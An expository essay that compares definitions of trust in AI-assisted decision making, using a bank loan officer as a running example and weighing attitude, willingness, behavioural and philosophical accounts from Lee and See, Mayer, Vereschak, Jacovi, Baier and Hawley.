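# The definition of trust in AI-assisted decision making

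## The setting, the main definitions and the words close to trust

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors choose treatments this way, some recruiters choose candidates and some judges decide sentences. Researchers who study this, many of them in psychology, ergonomics and human-computer interaction, often want to know whether the person trusts the system, but they disagree about what trust is. Some define it as an attitude, a way of thinking and feeling about the system. Others define it as a willingness to take a risk on the system, or as the act of following its advice. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine at all.

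In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of 83 experimental papers, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) define the setting by who makes the final decision. People and AI systems can share a decision in many ways, from an AI advising a person to a person advising an AI. Only cases where the person decides, using their own expertise along with the system's output, count as AI-assisted decision making. For example, a hiring system that recommends a candidate qualifies if the recruiter can still reject that candidate.

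Lending is another such case. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) listed credit and mortgage decisions among those that already had an AI element. For example, a man might apply to a bank for a loan to open a bakery. An AI system trained on the bank's past loans processes his file and recommends approving or refusing it. The loan officer reads the file and the recommendation, and she is free to overrule the system. When she decides, nobody knows whether the man will repay. If she approves the loan and he cannot repay, the bank loses money and she has to explain the loan to her manager. If she refuses and he would have repaid, the bank loses a customer and he doesn't get his bakery.

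The officer and the applicant are both vulnerable, meaning that they are exposed to a possible loss or harm that is uncertain in advance and depends on what the system does. The applicant, however, is a decision subject, meaning that the decision affects him but he does not operate the system. He may not even know that it exists. Vereschak and colleagues observe that most experiments give participants the officer's role.

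### Three definitions

Much of this work builds on a definition from research on organizations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which deals with relations such as those between managers and employees, defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to what another party does. The willingness rests on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting person, and it holds whether or not she can monitor or control the other. So a manager who is willing to delegate only because she can check every figure does not trust her employee in this sense.

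Mayer and colleagues separate the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. In their model, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives. If her trust is greater, she acts, and this action, which they call "risk taking in relationship", is an outcome of trust. For the loan officer, trust would be her willingness to let the recommendation decide the baker's application, and approving the loan because of it would be the risk she takes. The definition is awkward to apply to software because Mayer and colleagues meant it for another party whom the trusting person sees as acting "with volition", and a credit model is at best a doubtful case.

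Three years later Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, looked for an understanding of trust that several disciplines could share. They defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability", based on positive expectations of the other's intentions or behaviour. In the loan case, the officer has positive expectations if she believes that the system will help her and that bad outcomes from trusting it are absent or unlikely. *What is trust* (2011), a set of reading notes on the article, adds that trust is an underlying condition that can cause or result from behaviours such as cooperating and choices such as taking a risk, but is not itself a behaviour or a choice.

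Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They worried that people rely on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that an agent "will help achieve" her goals when she faces uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Vereschak and colleagues quote the definition without "help", but the word matters a little, since the loan officer can trust a system to contribute to a good decision without expecting it to deliver one alone.

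Mayer and colleagues named ability, integrity and benevolence as grounds for finding someone trustworthy. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Lee and See recast these as performance, process and purpose, because a machine has no volition and so no good will. For the bank's system, the new three are how often it gets loans right, whether its way of working suits the officer's task, and what its designers built it to do.

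McGrath and colleagues compared these three definitions with four others and found much the same ingredients in all of them, chiefly an expectation of good outcomes, usually from a specific party and under risk. The three differ on what kind of thing trust is and on the role of vulnerability. In the definitions by Mayer and colleagues and by Rousseau and colleagues, the trusting person is willing to accept vulnerability, whereas in Lee and See's, vulnerability is part of the situation she is already in. Lee and See's definition is among the most cited in research on AI, so "trust" on its own usually has their meaning there, and it helps if writers who mean something else say so.

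### Attitude, intention, behaviour

To organise earlier definitions of trust, Lee and See used a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The loan officer believes that the system was right about most of last year's applicants. From this and other experience she forms an attitude, which is that she thinks well of the system and expects it to help her. She then forms an intention, for example to go along with it on tomorrow's small-business files. Her behaviour is approving the baker's loan the next day. Her manager can look up the approval in the records, but can learn about her attitude only by asking her.

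Each step can fail to lead to the next. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. The officer might trust the system and still overrule it because she grew up in a bakery and trusts her own judgement more. Lee and See therefore define trust as the attitude. Defining it as the behaviour would confuse trust with workload, self-confidence and every other cause of that behaviour.

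Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, use a car's navigation system to show the same gap. A driver may sincerely report that she trusts it to find the best route in rush hour, and then stay on her usual road. They classify Lee and See's definition as an attitude and Mayer's as an intention, and they argue that using one word for both has confused the field. That is a fair reading, but the distinction is less clear than it looks, because Mayer and colleagues themselves call the willingness to be vulnerable an "attitude", one that a person can hold without any risk. Still, the difference matters in practice. If the loans are large enough, a loan officer can easily expect the system to be right about bakeries and yet not be ready to let it settle the bakery files.

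### Confidence, distrust, reliance, compliance and trustworthiness

Small changes to the loan scenario bring out the neighbouring terms.

Suppose the officer is in training and the loan files are invented. She still expects the system to do well, but she has nothing at stake, so Vereschak and colleagues would call her attitude *confidence*. Mayer and colleagues make a related distinction, taken from the sociologist Luhmann, in which a person who never considers the alternatives is confident, while one who sees that she could be let down and goes ahead anyway is trusting. Both senses of confidence differ from self-confidence, which is the officer's faith in her own judgement, and from the confidence score that some systems print next to a recommendation.

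A loan officer remembers that her system recommended a string of loans last year that went bad, and she now expects it to fail her. This expectation is *distrust*. Researchers dispute whether distrust is the bottom of the trust scale or a separate attitude that can exist alongside trust. Lee and See use the word differently, for trust that falls short of what the automation can do. By their usage, an officer who expects little from a bad system does not distrust it, because her low trust matches its ability.

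*Reliance* is behaviour in which a person lets the system's output shape her decision. For example, a loan officer might skim a baker's bank statements because the screen already shows "approve". *Compliance* is narrower and means following one particular recommendation. If the bank required officers to follow the AI, compliance would rise to 100 per cent, but the officer's attitude towards the AI need not change. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about people at work, where control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. A strict enough rule also makes this a borderline case of AI-assisted decision making, since the officer signs but hardly decides. Usage of the two terms is inconsistent. Many papers use "reliance" to mean compliance. Vereschak and colleagues define compliance as asking for a recommendation, but later in the same review use it for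 how far people change a decision after seeing one.

A system's *trustworthiness* is the extent to which it has the properties that make trust in it justified. If the bank installs a more accurate model overnight behind the same screen, the system becomes more trustworthy, but the officer's trust does not change. *Perceived trustworthiness* is her judgement of those properties. A new logo and smoother wording on the old model might raise it without improving the model, and her judgement would then be mistaken. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers may be able to program a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust.

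Perceived trustworthiness is so close to the attitude of trust that some authors merge them. Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping the word "trust" for the intention. Vereschak and colleagues argue for keeping the two separate. A patient can find a doctor trustworthy because of her many diplomas and good recommendations, yet not trust her. Judging someone's trustworthiness also puts nobody at risk.

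### What a report of higher trust can mean

Suppose the bank adds a written explanation to every recommendation, and two teams test the change. One team asks officers to rate how much they trust the system, and the other counts how often officers follow its recommendations. Both numbers go up, and both teams conclude that explanations increase trust. But officers in the first study might have given higher ratings without changing how they made decisions, and officers in the second might have followed the system more often because they were tired and the explanations were long.

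Published studies differ in this way. Ashoori and Weisz analysed ratings from 320 people who had read short descriptions of decision processes, such as a chef planning meals with an AI model's help or an AI model setting a prison sentence. Participants marked how far they agreed with statements such as "This decision-making process is trustworthy". Ratings were higher when people could examine how the model reached its result, and when the model came with information about its training and testing. Ashoori and Weisz chose the attitude definition because it let them ask about hypothetical situations. Their participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so higher trust in this study means a better opinion of a described process. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, measures the next step after attitude, "intended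 reliance", which is the participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks.

Studies that measure both attitude and behaviour can find that the two differ. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their own judgements about as much on the advice of either. Researchers using only the questionnaire would have found lower trust in AI, while those looking only at the judgements would have found no difference. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was terrible at maths but relied on it anyway, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. These were interviews, so the evidence of reliance comes partly from the students' own recollections, but the loan officer under a strict rule would show the same pattern.

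Studies of trust in human-like agents, a neighbouring field, mostly rely on questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, found 46 studies that used self-report alone and 7 that inferred trust from what people did. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on robots, found no definition of trust in almost 30% of its articles. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) find that "perceived trust" is used for what people report and "demonstrated trust" for what they do, which is close to what other authors call reliance.

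The field has still not settled on one definition. Two papers from November 2026 define trust differently. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on health questions put to chatbots, follows Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on personal and moral advice, takes trust to involve a willingness to accept vulnerability. Both distinguish trust from reliance.

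Scholars therefore define trust in competing ways. Vereschak and colleagues, building on Lee and See, hold that trust is an attitude and exists only where a person is vulnerable and has positive expectations. A 2024 proposal would add the condition that the task be complex. The followers of Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness or an intention. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, describe a behavioural tradition in which trust is a rational choice that shows in what people do, such as making a cooperative move in a game. Everett and colleagues discuss philosophers who hold that trust needs a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. On this view, the loan officer can rely on her system, as she relies on her chair, but cannot trust it.

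## Trust as an attitude with vulnerability and positive expectations

Vereschak and colleagues name vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude as the three elements of trust, and some researchers have used them almost as a checklist. Vereschak and colleagues identified the elements partly by counting phrases in published definitions and partly by borrowing from social science, which provides most of the support.

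### Counting the definitions

The 83 papers came from the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computing research. To choose search terms, Vereschak and colleagues ran a trial search and then went by hand through all 8,108 papers that three conferences had published from 2005 to 2020. The final search returned 5,026 papers, and they excluded 4,772 because of their format, aim or the kind of system involved. The principal investigator read the remaining 254 in full, then read them again two weeks later in a new random order without looking at the first set of notes. This left 83 papers that reported experiments on people's trust in an AI system in which the participant made the final decision.

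Only 22 of the 83 papers define trust, and they use 11 different definitions. Ten papers use Lee and See's, three use Mayer and colleagues', and another three use Madsen and Gregor's. Madsen and Gregor define trust as the extent to which a user is confident in an AI aid's advice and willing to act on it.

Vereschak and colleagues counted all 11 definitions as describing an attitude, 8 as mentioning positive expectations and 3 as mentioning vulnerability. Only Lee and See's definition and Mayer's have all three elements, but they are popular, so at least half of the 22 papers used one of them.

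The exact paper counts are slightly uncertain. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* gives the wording of all 11 definitions but slightly different counts, such as five papers for Mayer's, probably because it dates from September 2020, a few months before the final search. Two of the 11 definitions are also almost word for word the same, though credited to different people. None of this changes the overall finding that three quarters of the papers had no definition.

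Vereschak and colleagues say the phrases reflect three elements long known in economics, psychology and sociology. They also cite social scientists for the claim that trust cannot exist without vulnerability and positive expectations.

### The patient and the doctor

To explain the elements of trust, Vereschak and colleagues imagine a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment might fail or cause severe side effects, and nobody can be sure beforehand. The doctor may be able to estimate the odds, such as a 30 per cent chance of full recovery, or the odds and even the possible side effects may be unknown. Some writers call the first case risk and the second ambiguity, and vulnerability covers both.

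The patient also needs positive expectations. If he expects nothing good from the treatment, he does not trust the doctor, even if he goes along with it. Vereschak and colleagues hold that trust can form only if a person thinks that bad outcomes from trusting do not exist or are very unlikely. Taken literally, this would rule out trust in the treatment with a 30 per cent chance of full recovery. The expectation makes more sense if it is about the doctor's advice. The patient can think that the treatment will probably fail and still believe that following this doctor won't leave him worse off than ignoring her. Similarly, a loan officer may know that some approved loans go bad whoever picks them, and still expect her system to help.

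Finally, the patient's trust is an attitude, a way of feeling about the doctor's suggestion. He might trust the suggestion but be unable to afford the treatment, or trust it a little but not enough to go ahead. He might also take the treatment without any trust because he has no other option.

### Taking the elements away

The more interesting argument removes one element at a time and asks what is left.

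Suppose a patient has a mild illness and the treatment is unlikely to do harm. He follows the advice without considering any alternative because he thinks he can only gain. Vereschak and colleagues describe this as confidence in the advice. If the danger to his health grows, he may look into alternatives or think about refusing. If he then decides to follow the advice despite the possible side effects, he trusts it.

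If the danger is real but the patient has no positive expectations, Vereschak and colleagues think it more appropriate to speak of distrust. A researcher who studies whether the patient follows the doctor's advice or asks for it is studying behaviour, and the right words for that are reliance or compliance. If the patient is only judging the doctor's qualities, he has a view of her trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes a process in which a person assesses a system and forms a perception of its trustworthiness, on which she can then base her trust.

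If trust requires vulnerability, 12 of the experiments on "trust" in the sample studied something else, because they gave participants nothing to lose.

### How well the argument holds

Counting phrases can show how researchers use a word, but it can't show that an element is necessary. Vulnerability appears in only 3 of the 11 definitions, while "confident" or "confidence" appears in 4. By frequency, confidence would belong in the definition of trust before vulnerability, yet Vereschak and colleagues want to keep confidence separate from trust. The 11 definitions are also a small sample, and they aren't independent, because many of them build on Mayer's, as Vereschak and colleagues note. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, mention a content analysis of 72 definitions of trust between people, with 273 related terms.

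The best reply is that the claim of necessity comes from the social scientists. The count was never meant to prove that claim, and mostly shows how much of their account AI research had left out. That seems right, but it means the removal test has to support the claim of necessity.

Vereschak and colleagues apply the test unevenly. They say that only three of the 11 definitions describe confidence, although eight leave out vulnerability. All three contain the word "confident" or "confidence", as Madsen and Gregor's does. The other five that leave out vulnerability could be defended on the grounds that a definition need not list a condition that its setting supplies. For example, one of these five comes from a study of drivers using adaptive cruise control, and a driver on a road is vulnerable whether or not the definition mentions it. But Madsen and Gregor could make the same defence, since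 someone who is willing to act on a machine's advice usually has something to lose. The test is therefore better suited to deciding whether a situation involves trust than to classifying definitions by their wording.

The weakest step is treating the absence of positive expectations as distrust. A loan officer using a new system for the first time may expect neither good nor bad from it. She doesn't trust it yet, but she doesn't distrust it either. An easy fix that keeps the main claim is to call the absence of positive expectations a lack of trust, and to use "distrust" only when a person expects the system to fail or to harm their interests.

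Vereschak and colleagues also report that researchers now tend to see trust and distrust as separate constructs that can both be high at once. This poses a harder problem, because if trust requires positive expectations and distrust means that they are missing, nobody can have both towards the same thing. The solution is to say that they concern different things. For example, the officer may trust the system on applicants with a salary and distrust it on bakeries. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith et al., 2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree at least that a person can trust someone for one task and not for another. But then researchers have to run the removal test separately for each task, because a single question about "the system" will mix the answers for different tasks.

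The distinction between trust and confidence raises a similar difficulty. A confident patient thinks the treatment can only make him better off. But under the literal wording of the condition for trust, a trusting patient may also think that bad outcomes do not exist. If both patients can believe the same thing, only the actual danger separates them, and vulnerability would have to be a fact about the situation. Elsewhere, though, Vereschak and colleagues ask experimenters to make participants *feel* that something is at stake, which someone who sees no possible harm wouldn't feel. The account is most coherent if the trusting person thinks harm is possible but unlikely, which means dropping "do not exist" from the condition.

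Vereschak and colleagues class all 11 definitions as describing an attitude, but they give no argument for this, and it may be the least informative of the three counts. Mayer's definition uses the word "willingness", which Wisniewski and colleagues class as an intention. Another definition refers to "a relationship between two entities", and a third includes the likelihood of following a robot's decisions, which is close to behaviour. A practical defence is that the most important distinction for someone designing an experiment is between what she can and can't observe, and she can't observe willingness.

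Baltes and colleagues give the attitude view some support, since they find that philosophy and psychology both treat trust as an attitude. But they also report that most philosophers see trust as a kind of reliance with some extra factor, so the two fields may agree less than this suggests. A drawback of grouping willingness with other attitudes is that questions about how good a system is and whether someone would let it decide both count as questions about the attitude, though people may answer them differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024), which Vereschak co-wrote, makes finer distinctions by mapping ideas about appropriate trust, roughly trust that matches what a system can do, onto beliefs, intentions and actions.

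Vereschak and colleagues chose Lee and See's definition because it contains the three elements and was the most common. They admit that it seems redundant, since it mentions both "uncertainty" and "vulnerability" and vulnerability already includes uncertainty. The overlap does little harm, and uncertainty doesn't always involve vulnerability. For example, a person can be uncertain about a quiz answer without being vulnerable. They also think that mentioning uncertainty highlights situations where nobody can estimate the odds. This defence is slightly odd, because their own definition of vulnerability already covers those situations.

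The slip over reliance and compliance matters more to anyone who uses the review. Vereschak and colleagues first define reliance as the decision to follow a recommendation and compliance as the decision to ask for one, but they swap the two definitions when they discuss measurement. Their discussion of how to set up a task fits the second version, so the first probably mixes up "former" and "latter". Of the 25 papers that recorded behaviour, 18 counted how often participants followed the system's recommendations and only 4 counted how often they asked for them.

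Even with the slip corrected, the review's terms are hard to compare with those in other work, although it urges researchers to choose their terms with care. In the second version, a participant overrelies when she asks for advice that costs her more than it is worth, and overcomplies when she accepts wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice, so comparing the two sets of "overreliance" figures would mean comparing two different mistakes.

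### A test on users of a bird app

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) applied this scheme in *Humans, AI, and Context*, for which they interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They restated the three elements (attitude, vulnerability and positive expectations) as the common core of Mayer's and Lee and See's definitions, and restated the neighbouring terms as well. They explained that counting whether people follow an AI's advice measures reliance, while asking people to rate their trust measures an attitude, which is only confidence if they have nothing at risk.

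Kim and colleagues first asked whether "trust" was the right word for how participants felt about the app. They found it easy to establish that participants had positive expectations, since they used the app expecting it to help them. Relying on that alone would mean inferring an attitude from behaviour, which the scheme warns against. The interviews give better evidence, because most participants said the app seemed to be right nine or ten times out of ten.

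Vulnerability was harder to establish. Eight of the 20 participants said that they would lose "nothing material" if the app misidentified a bird. Eleven said that they would feel let down because they cared about getting birds right, and two worried about misleading other people or harming conservation work. These groups overlap, but Kim and colleagues list no loss of any kind for five of the eight. They still concluded that the participants trusted the app, though with different amounts at stake.

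That is defensible for the group as a whole. The definition of vulnerability requires an uncertain outcome with a possible bad consequence but sets no minimum size for that consequence, so a birdwatcher's disappointment can count. For the five people who named no loss, the removal test suggests confidence rather than trust. Kim and colleagues would have needed to classify each person separately, but their discussion moves from individual answers to a conclusion about the whole group.

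The distinction between attitude and behaviour proved more useful. Participants said they trusted the app but accepted its answers selectively, and four ignored identifications they couldn't verify. If Kim and colleagues had logged only which answers people accepted, they might have concluded that trust was low.

Benk and colleagues agree with Vereschak and colleagues that researchers fail to build their definitions of trust into their experiments, but they do not adopt the same boundaries for what counts as trust. Their review of 1,156 articles includes studies of trusting attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviours, as long as the researchers called what they measured "trust". This is a sensible way to map a whole field, but it includes work that does not count as trust under the three-element account.

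### Whether papers now define trust

Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether papers define trust or use an established model of it depends heavily on the field. Baltes and colleagues searched for "trust" in the titles and abstracts of 2,670 papers from leading software engineering venues between 2022 and 2024. Of the 58 papers that mentioned it, three defined it and one used an established model. Some research on coding assistants equates trust with how often developers accept the generated code, which is compliance under the three-element account. In information systems, a field close to management research, Baltes and colleagues found that 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model of trust.

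In research on robots, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* found that almost 30 per cent of its 34 articles gave no definition of trust, and about as many used one their authors had put together themselves. Six used Lee and See's definition and two used Mayer's. In healthcare, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) found definitions in 15 of 40 papers, with no two alike. One is Lee and See's, word for word. Another calls trust a "psychological mechanism" that drives clinicians to adopt a technology, which makes adoption part of the definition.

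*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) counts 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The most common dimensions are transparency, explainability and reliability. Vereschak and colleagues would class these as trustworthiness because they are properties of a system, while trust requires a person who is exposed to a possible loss.

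The most encouraging figure comes from Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), who found in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* that 21 of 33 papers from January 2023 to June 2025 (64 per cent) defined trust, against 27 per cent in the review by Vereschak and colleagues. Some of the rise may be real, but the two samples are hard to compare because Abramson and colleagues kept only studies of how an interface or other design feature affects trust, and 33 papers is not many. The 21 papers drew on nine different sources for their definitions, most often Lee and See (six papers) and Mayer (four). Abramson and colleagues chose Mayer's definition for their own review, and so defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable.

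## Trust as willingness, as behaviour, or as a relation machines cannot enter

Some critics of the three-element account think trust takes more than an attitude, because a person can think well of a system and never risk anything on it. Others think researchers should study what people do, because attitudes can't be observed. Many philosophers think that whatever the loan officer feels about her system, it can't be trust, because a credit model has no good will to trust in.

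### Weighing the system against the alternative

People who say they trust something often still take precautions. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, a homeowner says she trusts her cameras to detect intruders while she is away for a month, but asks a friend to check the house. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, she doesn't trust the cameras, because she isn't willing to let the safety of her house depend on them.

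In the model that Wisniewski and colleagues propose, a person compares what she expects to happen if she uses the system with what she expects to happen if she does without it, and ends up either willing or unwilling to be vulnerable to the system in this situation. They call the first expectation "perceived trustworthiness", the second "perceived risk", and the resulting willingness "trust". The word "risk" is confusing here because most readers would take it to mean the danger of following the system, but in this model it covers all the prospects without the system, including good ones.

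Suppose the loan officer has 100 bakery applications to decide, and each wrong decision costs the bank £20,000. She thinks the system would get 10 of them wrong and she would get 20 wrong on her own. She expects to lose £200,000 if she follows the system and £400,000 if she doesn't, so she is willing to follow it. Now suppose she grew up in a bakery and thinks she would get only 8 wrong. She then expects to lose £160,000 on her own, so she is no longer willing to follow the system, although her opinion of it is the same.

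Two officers with the same opinions can also weigh them differently. Suppose both think that nine of the system's ten mistakes would cost £10,000 each and the tenth would cost £150,000, because it occasionally approves an enormous loan. The total is £240,000, well below the £400,000 they expect to lose on their own. An officer who goes by the total will follow the system, but one who mostly fears a single very large loss will not.

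The model gives a better definition of appropriate trust than one that only compares a person's opinion of a system with the system's real ability. Suppose an officer knows that the system gets 10 files in 100 wrong, and thinks she would get 20 wrong when she would really get 5. Her opinion of the system is accurate, but she shouldn't follow it because she would make fewer mistakes on her own. Wisniewski and colleagues would class a decision to follow it as inappropriate trust. A researcher who checked only her opinion of the system would miss her mistake, which was about her own ability.

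The model gives some odd results as a definition of trust. The officer who grew up in a bakery thinks the system is right nine times out of ten, but because she prefers her own judgement, her decision counts as distrust under the model. Most people would say that she trusts the system fairly well and trusts herself more. The model also changes the theory it builds on. In Mayer and colleagues' version, a person's willingness to be vulnerable is compared with the risk, and the result is an act. Wisniewski and colleagues quote that passage but insert "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after the word "trust", which makes willingness the result of the comparison. In Mayer's theory, an officer can trust the system in general and still decline one especially dangerous loan, but in the newer model, declining that loan because of the danger means she doesn't trust the system on it.

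The model therefore explains well how people decide whether to use a system, but it is more doubtful as an account of what "trust" means. Its main strength is that researchers who use it have to consider what the person would do without the AI, which questionnaires about the AI leave out.

### Reading trust from what people do

If people's words and actions can conflict, a researcher might prefer to go by the actions. Raees and Papangelis found that others call trust measured this way "demonstrated trust". A loan officer can give the system five stars without losing anything, but if she relies on it to approve loans that go bad, she has to answer for them. Applicants are also affected by her decisions rather than by her opinion of the system.

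The trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, is a standard way for experimental economists to measure trust. One player receives some money, say £10, and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter usually triples whatever she sends, and the second player decides how much to give back. If she sends £6, he receives £18. If he returns half, she finishes with £13, which is more than the £10 she started with. If he returns nothing, she finishes with £4. A purely selfish second player would always return nothing, so the amount she sends measures her trust, and the amount he returns measures his trustworthiness.

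Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place. Everett and colleagues object that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. The objection is right about the second player. A person who returns £9 gives up money he could have spent, but an AI gives up nothing, so the money it returns can't show trustworthiness in the same sense.

The first player is a harder case, because she can still lose real money. Replacing her human partner with an AI may remove a weakness of the game, since people sometimes send money out of generosity and few feel generous towards a program. But she used to bet that her partner would resist the temptation to keep the money, and an AI that has no use for money isn't tempted. She is now betting on a rule that somebody wrote, which is closer to playing a slot machine with unknown odds.

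This problem is specific to the game. The officer's decisions can be costly even if the bank's system has no motives, because the bank loses money when she approves a bad loan. Researchers can observe whether she follows recommendations, hands a task to the system, or changes her mind after seeing its output.

The deeper problem is that each of these acts can have several causes. Everett and colleagues point out that when people change their judgements after an AI's advice, other researchers call it persuasion and do not mention trust. People also often depend on things they do not trust. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The neighbours may have no other shop and so keep buying there, but now "with suspicion and anxiety". A count of their purchases would show no change. Benk and colleagues likewise say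 that researchers need to allow for "reliance without trust" on AI systems.

Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that a good experiment removes causes of use other than trust by giving people a free choice and enough time. Wisniewski and colleagues agree that use can measure trust if researchers control for such factors. But researchers need an idea of trust that is separate from the act to know which causes to remove, so behaviour is a poor definition of trust even though it is good evidence of it in a well-designed study.

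### Trust that a contract will hold

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) treat trust as an attempt to anticipate what those we depend on will do when things could go wrong. By their definition, a person trusts an AI model if she perceives it as capable of keeping a particular *contract* and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any behaviour that she counts on, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The bank's system might have separate contracts to predict repayment correctly, treat applicants of different races equally and keep their files private. An officer can trust it to keep one of these but not the others.

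Jacovi and colleagues also use a loan officer as an example. To trust a credit score, she must see a default as a bad outcome and recognise that the score could be wrong. An officer who thinks the system is infallible perceives no risk, so she doesn't trust it. This agrees with the most coherent reading of the three-element account, on which a trusting person thinks harm is possible but unlikely. They also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust, since an officer who distrusts the system refuses to be vulnerable to it because she believes it may let her down.

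Naming the contract explains how it can be reasonable to trust a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss. Suppose a model is right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the officer can sensibly trust the model on salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy is still 50%. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends less on its general performance than on whether users can tell the cases it handles well from those it handles badly.

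They also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust in the model is *warranted* if that capability causes the trust. Suppose two officers both trust their bank's model to be right, one because she has followed its results for a year and the other because the screen looks expensive. If the model got worse behind the same screen, the first officer's trust would eventually fall and the second officer's wouldn't. The second officer's trust is unwarranted even if the model performs well every time she uses it.

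Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model, and then measuring it again. They can handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted. Few studies do anything like this, and the result depends on when trust is measured again. The officer who relies on a year of results may need months to notice that the model has got worse. If the researchers asked her the same afternoon, they would find no change and wrongly conclude that her trust was unwarranted.

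Warranted trust can also be too high. An officer's trust might rise and fall with the model's accuracy yet always be ten points above it. Jacovi and colleagues treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as roughly the same idea, but this officer's trust would be warranted by their definition and badly calibrated.

The weakest step in Jacovi and colleagues' account is their distinction between trust and reliance. They use "trust" only where the user attributes intentions to the system, and "reliance" for cases like a stool holding somebody's weight. But many loan officers probably see a credit score as more like the stool. Two officers could then have the same expectations and face the same losses, and only the one who imagines that the system means well would trust it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the system has no real intentions, so their distinction depends on the user being mistaken about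 this.

### Good will and commitment

Philosophers distinguished trust from reliance long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. Baier noted a "strange silence" about trust among moral philosophers, and asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. She answered that when we trust people, we rely on their good will towards us. Kant's neighbours, for example, told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on any concern for them. As a first definition, Baier proposed that to trust someone is to accept that they could treat you with malice or indifference, but not expect them to.

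Baier adds that a person who trusts usually leaves something she values in someone else's care and gives him some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted her with, even if she meant well. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier explicitly says that a trusting person believes in the other's competence as well as their good will.

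Suppose the loan officer trusts a colleague to check the baker's file while she is away. If he approves it unchecked so that he can go home early, he has betrayed her. If the AI system approves the file because of a software fault, she may be furious. But the system never cared about her or the baker, so on Baier's view she relied on it and it failed, without betraying her.

Good will is a demanding condition for trust, and the philosopher Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 against requiring it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that she replaced it with commitment. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges how much he needs. A colleague might come to rely on his leftovers, but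 he never committed to feeding her, so she doesn't trust him to do so, and she has no complaint if one day he eats it all.

Hawley's account also explains distrust, which she thought rival accounts explained badly. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it. In one example from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, people rely on a table to hold things up without trusting it. In another, nobody at work relies on a colleague to buy champagne, but that doesn't mean they distrust him, since he never owed them any. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, argues against Hawley's account and then suggests a way to repair it.

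Jacovi and colleagues took their idea of a contract from Hawley and Tallant, and they like the word partly because it implies an obligation on the AI's developer. But they count trusting a model because one trusts its developer as trust between people, which their definition excludes. Their definition therefore borrows the idea of commitment but leaves out the only party that could have made one. Hawley's account seems to describe the bank example more simply, with the officer relying on the model and trusting the company that promised it would work.

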